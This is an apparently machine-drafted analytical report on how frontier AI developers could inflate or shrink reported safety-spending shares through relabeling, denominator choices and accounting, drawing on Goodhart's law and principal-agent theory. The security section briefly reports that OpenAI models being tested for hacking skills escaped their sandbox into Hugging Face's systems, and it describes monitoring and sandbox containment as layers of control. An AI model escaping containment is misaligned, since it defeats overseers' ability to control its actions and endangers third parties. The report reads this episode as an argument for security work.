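# Relabeling and Gaming When AI Developers Must Disclose Safety Spending

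## What a safety-spending disclosure would report

A safety-spending disclosure is a statement by an artificial intelligence company of how much it devotes to making its systems safe. The disclosures would come from frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models. Some of their researchers work on making models more capable, and others work on keeping models from causing harm. If developers had to publish the balance between the two, customers, investors and lawmakers could compare the companies, which would presumably put some pressure on the one that ranked last.

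A developer under that pressure could do more safety work. It could also relabel, moving existing work into the reported category without changing the work. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. How much a developer can relabel depends partly on what the figure includes.

### The parts of the figure

The reported safety share is whatever the developer classes as safety, divided by a stated total. The safety figure can be measured in money, staff or compute (the use of computer chips to train, test and run models). The total could be all spending, research spending alone or all compute. Both figures cover some period, such as a quarter or a year. Each of these choices can change the share substantially, even if nobody at the company works differently.

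A lab's reported safety share depends on which compute it counts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model with a hypothetical lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The lab's safety share is 5 percent of all compute. If the lab leaves out the compute that serves customers, the share rises to 5 parts in 55, or 9.1 percent. If its accountants then reclassify 20 of the 50 points of capability research as product development and exclude those too, the share becomes 5 in 35, or 14.3 percent, nearly triple the original figure with no change in how the lab uses its compute.

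The reported share also depends on the unit. A safety group might have 10 percent of a lab's research staff but only 5 percent of its research compute. Money combines the two but raises accounting questions, such as whether to count a chip's full cost in the year of purchase or spread it over the chip's working life. Compute has the advantage that outsiders can detect and quantify it, as Gan notes from earlier work on monitoring, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, so an outsider has a decent chance of checking a lab's total compute but a much poorer chance of checking how much of it went to safety. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, with no separate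 hardware for safety work that could be metered.

The period can mislead because the totals grow so fast. Compute in Gan's scenario doubles every six months, so a lab that holds its safety share at 5 percent can truthfully announce after half a year that it has doubled its safety compute. A fixed amount of compute, by contrast, becomes a smaller share as the total grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. A percentage is close to meaningless in this industry without the date of the total it refers to. If a company's total compute doubled every year, an amount equal to 20 percent of the total at the start would equal 1.25 percent of it four years later.

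### How a developer could raise the figure

Suppose that Gan's imaginary lab has to publish its safety share of research compute, now 9.1 percent, and would like to publish one-third.

The developer could raise safety's share of research compute to the target by moving 13.3 points of compute from capability research to safety research, leaving 36.7 points for capability and 18.3 for safety. If it took the compute from serving customers instead, it would need to move 20 points, because total research compute would also grow. Either way, some people and chips would switch to different work.

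The lab can also reach a one-third share by relabeling, without anyone changing what they work on. It reclassifies 13.3 of its 50 points of capability research, a little over a quarter, as safety. The third possibility is false reporting, where the lab publishes a figure that its own records contradict, either by inventing spending or by including work that plainly fails the definition it claims to apply. The published share is the same in every case, so a reader who has only that number cannot tell which happened.

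The difference between adding safety compute and relabeling existing compute is large if safety research does what its advocates hope. In Gan's baseline scenario, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Gan says these numbers come from risk judgments and are not estimates, so they carry little weight as forecasts. The scenario is still informative about the mechanism, because the extra compute lowers the risk by building up knowledge about safety. Relabeling existing compute would not add to that knowledge.

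If a disclosure rule doesn't define "safety spending", relabeling would be legal because "safety" has several ordinary meanings. Companies that run online services already use "trust and safety" for work against abuse of their products, such as moderation, fraud control and the enforcement of usage policies. A developer that counted its moderators' pay as safety spending would be using the word in this sense, so its statement would not be false. An auditor would find that the company paid the moderators and that the sums add up.

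If the rule instead covers only core risk research, meaning research whose main purpose is to understand or reduce severe risks from advanced AI, the same ledger entry for moderators becomes a misstatement. A tighter definition therefore turns some lawful relabeling into false reporting. A regulator could punish that, but the change seems unlikely to have much effect unless somebody checks the ledger.

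Reclassification can be legitimate. A company that has never counted its safety work has to decide team by team what counts, and it may well find work in its security or product groups that clearly qualifies. Dual-use research, which makes a model safer and also more capable or easier to sell, has no single correct place in the accounts. A jump in reported safety spending in the first year or two would therefore be weak evidence of either new effort or bad faith.

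### Mandates, floors and subsidies

How much a developer gains from a high figure depends on the kind of rule. A disclosure mandate requires developers to report a figure but sets no minimum, so any reward has to come from readers, such as a bank choosing a supplier, a researcher choosing an employer, or a legislator deciding whom to call to a hearing. If none of them pays attention, the developer gains nothing from a higher figure, whether it inflated the figure or spent more on safety. If they do pay attention, the developer's position relative to its rivals probably matters most, so when one company uses a generous definition of safety spending, the others have a reason to adopt it.

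A spending floor requires the safety share to reach a minimum level, so it rewards labs only for reaching that level. With a floor of 33 percent, a lab at 32 percent has a strong reason to find one more percentage point somewhere, while a lab at 40 percent gains nothing from another point and could let its share fall. The result would probably be bunching, an unusual cluster of companies reporting shares just above the floor. The AI Futures Project, whose proposal Gan takes as a starting point, wants a floor of this kind for the share of compute that goes to transparent safety research.

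Under a subsidy, such as the tax credit for safety research that some people in the United States advocate, each dollar of reported safety spending counts separately. The company has no threshold to meet and usually no ratio to raise by shrinking the denominator. At a credit rate of 20 percent, a company that relabels $100 million of engineering salaries as safety research gains $20 million, whether its safety share was 2 percent or 50 percent beforehand. Because the reward is cash, it doesn't depend on the company's reputation. Tax returns are also normally confidential, whereas competitors and former employees can challenge a published figure.

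One of these instruments can turn into another. A developer that expects a disclosure mandate to become a spending floor has a reason to establish a broad definition of safety spending before any requirement depends on it.

### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires developers to disclose what they spend on safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, involve third parties and protect their models from theft. A developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect then, but developers don't need a framework until January 2028, when yearly independent audits of whether they followed the required procedures also begin.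 The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, does address resources. According to ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, signatories must give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. The code does not require signatories to report the amount or share they provide.

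The closest thing to a spending rule is a California proposal, the Frontier AI Safety Act, which State Senator Josh Becker announced in October 2026. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), it would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification. KALW doesn't give the percentage. Separate recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration in November would have companies report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and would let the state cap that portion. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the plan but warns that the law must define AI research so that companies "can't relabel their way around" it, since they would be tempted to classify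 AI research as something else. The plan was still only a set of recommendations shortly before the legislature's December 7 return. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require published information, risk plans, incident reports and independent review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), which mentions no spending figure. Anthropic's proposed federal framework uses research spending above $1 billion a year as one of the tests for which developers of very large models it covers, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

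### The one-third proposal

The best-known figure for how much developers ought to spend comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kahneman and 22 other researchers. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper urges large technology firms and public funding bodies to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". It cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. That estimate counts publications, not spending, so the two figures don't measure the same gap, but the paper clearly calls for a very large shift.

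How large it would be depends on what "safety and ethical use" covers. Some of the listed problems are core risk research on almost any view, such as overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output, understanding the inner workings of models, and testing for dangerous capabilities. Others are much broader. The list includes reducing bias and integrating the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and a company adapting its chatbot for a new national market could claim to be doing some of that. It also includes tools to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence operations, which a developer might also sell as a security product. Another item is robustness, meaning reliable behavior in unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues themselves observe that some aspects of robustness improve as models get bigger, so on a generous reading, a developer could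 count part of the cost of training a bigger model as safety spending.

The breadth is deliberate, because the paper argues that present harms such as discrimination and future ones such as loss of control often share mechanisms and solutions, and that society has to deal with both. On that view, a developer would not be cheating by counting its work on bias. Loose wording also does little harm in an appeal to companies and funders, since nobody has to certify compliance with an appeal.

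If a legislature copied the sentence into a spending floor, a lab could comply by relabeling existing work. Gan's imaginary lab devotes 9.1 percent of its research compute to safety. If its work on robustness, bias and defenses against misuse made up about a quarter of what it had been calling capability research, it could count that work as safety and meet the one-third floor without doing anything new. That might satisfy a reader worried about discrimination, but a reader worried about losing control of advanced AI would see "one-third" and assume the lab was doing more than three times as much relevant work as it was.

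The denominator is also ambiguous. An "AI R&D budget" might or might not include the final training run of a commercial model, which can be described as research or as a production cost. The paper adds that one-third would be comparable to funding for AI capabilities. But if everything outside safety is capability research, capabilities would get twice as much as safety. The two would be equal only if another third went to something else, which the paper doesn't identify.

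## Which work could be relabeled as safety, and how

Imagine a developer that spends $10 billion a year, of which $200 million, or 2 percent, goes to core risk research. It also spends $300 million on trust and safety, $150 million on compliance (including legal and privacy work), $250 million on security and $500 million on post-training, which shapes how a model responds to people after its main training run. The post-training makes the model better at refusing dangerous requests and also more useful to customers. If the developer counts all five categories as safety, its safety share is 14 percent.

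These teams all exist and do the work their budgets describe, so the company would not be inventing anything. How misleading the 14 percent would be depends on how well the word "safety" fits each team's work, and it fits some much better than others.

### Trust and safety

Trust and safety staff try to stop people from using a model to hurt others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI, alongside losing control of it. The people who catch customers attempting such misuse may well work in trust and safety. Researchers at Georgetown University, who had no safety budget of their own to inflate, also used "safety" broadly. Their count of AI safety papers included subjects such as bias as well as existential risk, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study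 finds little research*.

But almost any company with users online needs a team like this. A marketplace or a dating app pays people to remove scammers, and would do so even if AI were harmless. The cost also grows with the number of users. If the developer in the example doubled its customers and its moderators, it would add $300 million to its reported safety spending without learning anything about how to control an advanced model.

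OpenAI already uses the label "safety" for both sorts of work. Its *Safety* news page includes Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and new protections for teenagers.

An analyst who reviews flagged accounts might ban a group of people paying with stolen credit cards and, the same day, find a user who has spent a week asking how to grow a pathogen. The second case is about as close to severe risk as trust and safety work gets, but both reach her through the same queue and software. Counting all of her salary as safety spending is too generous, but counting none of it seems too strict. The company could log her hours by case, but it would still have to decide how much of the cost of the software that flagged both accounts to count.

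### Compliance, legal, privacy and security

Security has the best claim in this group to count as safety work. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it works, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security teams also try to keep models from escaping. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the protections the company has built up since then as layers, so that if alignment fails, sandboxing or monitoring may still prevent harm. OpenAI relies more on the sandbox during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and tests the sandbox by having its strongest models try to break out. On this view, an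 engineer who cuts a training cluster off from the internet is doing safety work as much as an alignment researcher is.

An AI developer would need a security department even if its models were harmless, because it has to protect payroll records, customer data, and training methods that are worth a great deal to competitors.

Most compliance and legal work has a weaker claim to count as safety, since answering a privacy regulator or defending a copyright suit is an ordinary cost of doing business. A lawyer who drafts the catastrophic-risk framework that California's SB 53 requires has a stronger claim, although the framework does little good unless engineers follow it. Policy staff are harder to classify. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to studying and addressing AI's risks, informing the public about them and advocating regulation.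 A company that grouped its work that way could count its lobbyists' pay as safety spending.

Anthropic's new computing clusters are a borderline case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, which make it harder for hackers to steal the weights and the underlying technology, and that it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Guarding the weights makes it less likely that a criminal or a hostile government gets hold of a dangerous model. Guarding the algorithms may also slow a dangerous race, but a company would do the same to protect its profits. Because the same restrictions serve both safety and profit, there is no obvious way to divide their cost between the two.

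Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei described that scale as typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. If so, the repairs look more like routine maintenance than a special effort to contain advanced AI, though some presumably fixed flaws that an escaping model could have used.

### Dual-use research

Post-training is the largest item in the example and the hardest to classify. Much of it is training from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method to teach an AI goals that nobody could write down as a formula. The method also helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

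*A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how the field's research topics rose and faded, counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, though the count is a rough proxy. It attributes the growth to the method no longer being a safety topic and becoming standard practice. A developer could reasonably have classed this work as safety in 2021. If it then kept the category and let the team grow with the product, its reported safety spending would have risen every year without any work being reclassified.

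Other research also serves both safety and commercial purposes. Robustness work prevents accidents and reduces customer complaints. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, might reveal that a model is deceiving its developers, and might also help engineers find out why it keeps failing at a commercial task. A developer can use an evaluation of how well a model breaks into computers to decide when to add safeguards, and a product team can use it to check whether its cybersecurity tool is improving. OpenAI's Safety page lists GPT-6 Cyber, which the company presents as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents", but labels the announcement "Product".

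Research can improve safety and also appeal to customers. A rule that excluded all research with commercial value would perversely penalize a lab for finding safety methods cheap enough to use. But if the lab would have done the research anyway, counting it as safety spending doesn't show what the lab gives up for safety.

One could sort research by how much a company gains from it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) sorts 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches and considers the companies' incentives to pursue each one. The potential gaps it identifies include multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from interacting AI systems, and model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately made to misbehave so researchers can study them. Spending on a neglected approach with little commercial payoff is better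 evidence of a lab's priorities than spending on human feedback. But an accountant can't easily apply this test, because it requires knowing what the company would have done if it didn't care about safety.

A regulator would be in an even worse position. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that companies know far more about their research than a regulator does, and that most of the research will probably mix safety and capabilities anyway. The paper models a rule that 25 percent of a developer's compute go to published safety research. It assumes that this research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent of compute spent on them directly, or a fifth as much per unit of compute. For ordinary post-training, the fraction would surely be much higher.

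Tuning a model's refusals shows why splitting the cost is difficult. Suppose a team trains a model to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent, and its first attempt also refuses a chemistry student who asks about pesticides. The team adds harmless questions to the training data and trains the model again. The new version is more useful because it refuses less, and it is arguably also safer, because a developer is more likely to keep a safeguard that doesn't annoy its customers. Both kinds of example go into one dataset and one training run, so the safety share of the cost depends on whether the company divides it by examples, staff hours or compute. In the $10 billion example, counting half of the post-training budget would add 2.5 percentage points to the safety share, and counting all of it would add 5.

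### How the accounts can change the share

Even a developer with a settled definition of safety has to decide which costs count as safety. Staff time is probably the most familiar problem. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic replied that all its key teams work on safety and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people there was much too low. That may well be true, but if safety is part of many people's jobs, somebody has to estimate how large a part. If managers at the developer in the example guessed that staff outside its safety teams, with a payroll of $2 billion, spend 10 percent of their time on safety, that would add $200 million to its reported safety spending, as much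 as it spends on core risk research.

A rule that counts work by its main purpose avoids those percentages, but the developer can choose the unit the rule applies to. Suppose a company has a safety team of 25 people and a separate department of 100, of whom 40 work on safety. If the rule applies to each group as a whole, the company reports 25 safety staff. If the company merges the two groups, 65 of the 125 people work on safety, so safety becomes the main purpose of the new department and the company can report all 125.

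Shared compute raises a similar question on a larger scale. OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Anthropic dedicates between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's 20 percent is measured against the monitored work alone, which makes it about 17 percent of the combined compute, and because the companies may be monitoring different things.

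Monitoring could easily cost more than safety research. Suppose the developer in the example spends $4 billion on serving customers, including monitoring of all their use that adds 20 percent to the other costs. The monitoring would cost about $667 million, more than three times the budget for core risk research. Some of it would catch fraud, and some might catch a model misbehaving. A more aggressive accountant could count more than the overhead as safety spending. If a training run takes place in a constantly monitored sandbox, the company could record the whole run as "secure training".

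Developers also choose how to price internal compute. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start projects, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). To include such credits in a spending report, a developer has to give them a dollar value, which could be what the chips cost to run or what a customer would have paid for them. If half of the $200 million for core risk research is compute at cost, and customers pay twice the cost, using the customer price raises the research budget to $300 million. Its share of total spending then rises from 2 to 3 percent if the company leaves the total at cost. Using the customer price can be reasonable, since it reflects the revenue the company gave up, but the company would have to value the rest of its internal compute the same way.

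A developer could easily rename its post-training group "Alignment and Post-Training." This would mainly fool outsiders, who often have little to go on except names. Glass.ai, for example, searched LinkedIn profiles and company websites. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, had a language model sort 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind into safety, capabilities and other work based on their titles. Both methods are sensible when companies publish nothing better, but they depend on how people describe their work. An auditor who could look at the projects should be much harder to fool.

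Real transfers of staff are harder to interpret. Mathur reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. The first group came mostly from pre-training, inference and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Anthropic is also improving its reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned. An engineer who built such environments both before and after the transfer might be doing different work or much the same work, and a headcount can't show which. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks at the same time, which suggests that the change went beyond reorganizing staff.

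Finally, the developer can choose which spending to count in the denominator. In the example, leaving out the $4 billion spent on serving customers raises the broad safety share from 14 to 23.3 percent. The table adds the categories one at a time.

| Work counted as safety | Running total | Share of all $10 billion | Share of the $6 billion left without customer-serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core risk research | $200 million | 2.0% | 3.3% |
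| Plus trust and safety | $500 million | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Plus compliance | $650 million | 6.5% | 10.8% |
| Plus security | $900 million | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Plus post-training | $1.4 billion | 14.0% | 23.3% |

Trust and safety is plausibly part of the cost of serving customers. If so, the 23.3 percent share is also inflated because the company removed the moderators' $300 million from the denominator but kept it in the numerator. Removing it from both would give 18.3 percent. In every version, the company spends the same $200 million on core risk research and its employees do the same work.

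### Reasons to report less

A developer could use the same methods to make its safety spending look smaller. It could record interpretability as debugging and tests for dangerous capabilities as quality control. If it moved half of the core risk research in the example into product budgets this way, the narrow share would fall to 1 percent.

It might do this to please investors, who could see safety spending as money not spent on growth. The little evidence available suggests that investors don't object. Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, and its shares rose 15.9 percent later that month on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading in a newly listed stock proves very little, and a delay is not a spending figure, but investors evidently didn't panic.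 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that other companies become more interested in a responsible practice once job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, a company that hid its safety work would lose some recruits.

Politics could be a stronger reason. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). A company wanting to stay on good terms with such officials might prefer to call its work "security" or "reliability". Governments have made similar changes. *A genealogy of AI safety* notes that in 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute,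 and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Legal exposure is another possible motive. A budget line for studying a particular danger shows that the company knew about the danger. After an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask why the company had spent $5 million studying the problem and released the model anyway. A vague entry for "model quality" would be weaker evidence of what the company knew. The motive is plausible, but there is little public evidence that any AI developer has acted on it.

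The companies' response to Mint suggests that they see some disadvantage in publishing a figure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that Glass.ai's estimates were too low but declined to provide their own. They may have been worried about lawsuits or competitors, or about having to defend the same number a year later. They may also never have calculated a total.

Some of what a developer gives up for safety would not appear in its spending. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. For two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. Revenue lost through a delay is not an expense, so a developer that held back a model could report a smaller share of spending on safety than a competitor that released one on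 time and hired more moderators.

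## When disclosure leads firms to relabel: the theory

A developer that has to publish its safety share could respond by doing more safety research, by relabeling, or by doing both. Economists have worried about similar responses since the 1970s, when central banks began setting targets for the money supply.

### Goodhart's law

The central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't set it directly, so they targeted some measure of the money supply. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country chose the measure that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that a stable statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it "for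 control purposes". He meant it as an offhand remark, based on a little evidence and no deep theory.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997. Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, was about British universities, where auditors looked less at students' education than at the universities' arrangements for it. Similarly, an audit of safety spending could establish what a developer paid for safety research, but not whether its models were any safer.

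A high safety share may well be a good sign today, when developers gain little by inflating it. It might stop being one if lawmakers started ranking companies by it.

### Four ways for the measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect a safety share, but only the adversarial one requires the developer's aims to differ from the regulator's.

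The regressional kind comes from error in the measure. If a reported share equals the true share plus some error, the labs with the highest reported shares will tend to have large errors as well as high true shares. Suppose one lab spends 5 percent of its budget on core risk research and reports 5 percent. Another spends 2 percent but reports 14 percent because it sincerely defines safety more broadly. A customer who picks the lab with the higher reported share gets the one doing less core risk research, though neither lab tried to mislead anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

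How much harm relabeling does depends on how large the errors in the measure can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal, with frequent large gaps favoring the strong law. Relabeling by itself is merely useless, but it becomes harmful if a high share reassures a bank enough to move its business from a careful lab to a careless one. Large gaps are probably not rare here, since accounting choices alone can move one company's share from 2 percent to over 20.

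Extremal failure happens when somebody relies on a relationship outside the range where it held. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A lab that raised its safety share from 2 to 4 percent could presumably find good projects to fund. If it had to reach 33 percent within a year, it would run short of experienced safety researchers and probably end up paying for much weaker work. Each dollar would then buy less safety, even though the extra spending was real.

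In the causal kind, the regulator's intervention breaks the relationship. Suppose that managers who worry about catastrophes tend both to fund safety research and to hold back risky models. A high share of spending on safety would then be a sign of caution. But forcing an indifferent lab to raise its share wouldn't make its managers cautious, so after the law passed, the share would be a weaker sign of how a lab behaves, even if every lab kept honest accounts.

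Relabeling is an adversarial failure of the type known as the cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In the general pattern Manheim and Garrabrant describe, someone finds a cause of the measure that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant. With a safety share, that cause is the definition of safety. A lab has little reason to revise its definition while the share is only an internal planning figure, but once customers or lawmakers reward a high share, changing the definition may be the cheapest way to raise it.

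A developer that expects lawmakers to favor labs with high safety shares could also act in advance, by steering its hiring toward research that counts as safety and also sells. Lawmakers who later favored labs with high safety shares would partly be favoring the labs with the most commercial research programs. The work itself would change, so this wouldn't be relabeling, and it would be hard to write a definition of safety that excluded it.

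### Rewarding one task among several

A reward for reported safety spending could also do harm without relabeling, by drawing effort away from safety work that nobody reports. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study how strongly an employer should reward work it can measure when the same person also does valuable work it can't measure. Their main example is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

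In their model the worker divides effort between the two tasks, and the best reward for the measured task depends on

B₁ − B₂d,

where B₁ is the value of another hour of measured work, B₂ is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra hour of measured work. (The full formula also shrinks the reward if the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.)

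Suppose safety researchers at a lab divide their time between projects that count toward the safety share and informal work that no budget records, such as talking a product team out of a risky release. An hour on a project is worth 1, an hour of persuasion is worth 3, and each extra hour on projects displaces half an hour of persuasion. The expression then equals 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so rewarding the share would do more harm than good. If each extra hour displaced only a tenth of an hour of persuasion, the expression would equal 0.7 and the reward would do more good than harm. The two kinds of work might also help each other, since people who have studied a model closely can give better warnings about it. In that case d is negative and the argument for rewarding the share gets stronger.

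Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may include no performance reward. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care. If the job is worthless without care and the builder can shift time freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed leads the builder to spend all of that time on speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum. This result holds only if the builder is willing to do some decent work without a bonus. Many safety researchers surely are, but it is less clear that their employers are. If a company would do no unmeasured safety work even without a reward for the measured kind, the reward can't crowd any out.

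The same framework can cover manipulation, including the manipulation of accounting figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that when manipulating a measure wastes resources, the best reward balances that waste against the real work it induces. A regulator who knew that developers would relabel might therefore still want to reward reported spending, but less strongly than if developers reported honestly.

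The regulator could also restrict activities that compete with safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that many offices ban personal phone calls, partly because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2 percent of working hours. Employers rely on such restrictions most when they have trouble measuring the work they want. The Newsom administration has recommended that California be able to cap the compute used by AI systems doing AI research. Such a cap would similarly limit a rival use of compute without anyone having to measure safety. Companies could still relabel AI research to get around the cap, as Wiblin warned.

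They also show that employers should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one worker and the easiest to measure to another, so that a strong reward for the easily measured tasks doesn't pull effort away from the rest. A lab could have one group run mandatory safety tests, with a target for how many it completes, and fund exploratory research from a fixed budget with no target. A single safety share does the opposite, because it combines both kinds of work in one number.

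All of this theory assumes an employer who sets the reward deliberately. Under a disclosure mandate, the reward would come from customers, recruits and legislators, none of whom would be trying to choose the best reward.

### A model of real and relabeled spending

A small model can show how audits affect a firm's choice between safety work and relabeling. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and its numbers are arbitrary.

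A developer adds an amount s of real safety spending and relabels an amount r of existing spending, so its reported safety spending rises by s + r. It gains b for each unit it reports, whether real or relabeled. The real spending costs cs²/2 and the relabeling costs kr²/2. Because of the squares, each unit costs more than the one before. This seems realistic because the first few safety researchers are the easiest to hire, and the first team a company relabels is the one whose work can most plausibly be called safety. Audits raise k, since an auditor may reject a doubtful entry or report it to a regulator.

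The developer chooses s and r to maximize

b(s + r) − cs²/2 − kr²/2.

The next unit of real spending costs cs, and the next unit of relabeling costs kr. The developer increases each until the next unit costs b, so s = b/c and r = b/k. The relabeled fraction of the reported increase is r/(s + r) = c/(c + k).

If b and c are both 4 and k is 1, the developer adds 1 unit of real spending and relabels 4, so 80 percent of the increase is relabeling. If stricter audits raise k to 4, the developer still adds 1 unit of real spending but relabels only 1, and the fraction falls to 50 percent. The audits make the published figure more accurate but don't lead to more safety work, because they don't make real work less expensive or better rewarded.

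The reported increase also falls, from 5 units to 2. Goodhart noticed that authorities who have set a target often want to show success, and may hold back from intervening when they see those they regulate manipulating the result. A governor who had taken credit for the 5 units would have good reason not to tighten the audits.

A tax credit works like disclosure in this model, except that the law sets b. Strict audits save taxpayers money but don't make AI safer, because the government gets 1 unit of new work either way. It pays for 5 units of safety spending under weak audits and 2 under strict ones.

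A spending floor changes the result. Suppose the developer has to raise its reported spending by T and gains nothing by going further. It chooses the cheapest mix of real spending and relabeling, in which the next unit of each costs the same, so cs = kr. Since s + r = T, real spending is Tk/(c + k). Raising k from 1 to 4 now increases real spending from 20 to 50 percent of T. For any given k, the relabeled fraction is the same as under disclosure, but because the developer still has to reach T, a higher k makes it replace some relabeling with real work. The table sets T at 5.

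| Rule | Audits | Real spending | Relabeled spending | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Weak (k = 1) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Disclosure | Strict (k = 4) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Floor | Weak (k = 1) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Floor | Strict (k = 4) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The advantage of a floor depends on the penalty for missing it. Meeting the floor costs the developer 10 under weak audits and 25 under strict ones. If the fine is 15, the developer complies under weak audits, but under strict audits it pays the fine and adds no safety spending. Stricter audits would therefore reduce the safety spending it adds unless the fine rose with them.

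The model also limits relabeling only by its cost, but in practice the developer would run out of work it could plausibly call safety. The developer from the previous section, with a budget of $10 billion, had $200 million of core risk research and $1.2 billion of other work that it might call safety. It could meet a 10 percent floor entirely by relabeling. A one-third floor would require $3.33 billion, so even after relabeling everything on the list it would be $1.93 billion short. It could still stretch the definition further or shrink the denominator, but a high floor is harder to meet by relabeling alone. However, a high floor is also more likely to push real money into weak projects.

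### If readers distrust the figure or ignore it

The claim that audits don't raise real spending under disclosure assumes that b stays the same. But readers who suspect that most of a figure is relabeling will presumably give the developer less credit for it, and audits could restore some of that credit.

Suppose readers would reward a unit of real spending with 4, but multiply that reward by the share of the reported increase they think is real. With weak audits they correctly guess 20 percent, so b is 0.8, and the developer adds 0.2 units of real spending and relabels 0.8. With strict audits they correctly guess 50 percent, so b is 2, and the developer adds 0.5 units and relabels 0.5. The developer adds two and a half times as much real spending under strict audits as under weak ones. The reported increase is 1 unit in both cases, so anyone who watched only the published total would wrongly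 conclude that the stricter audits had no effect.

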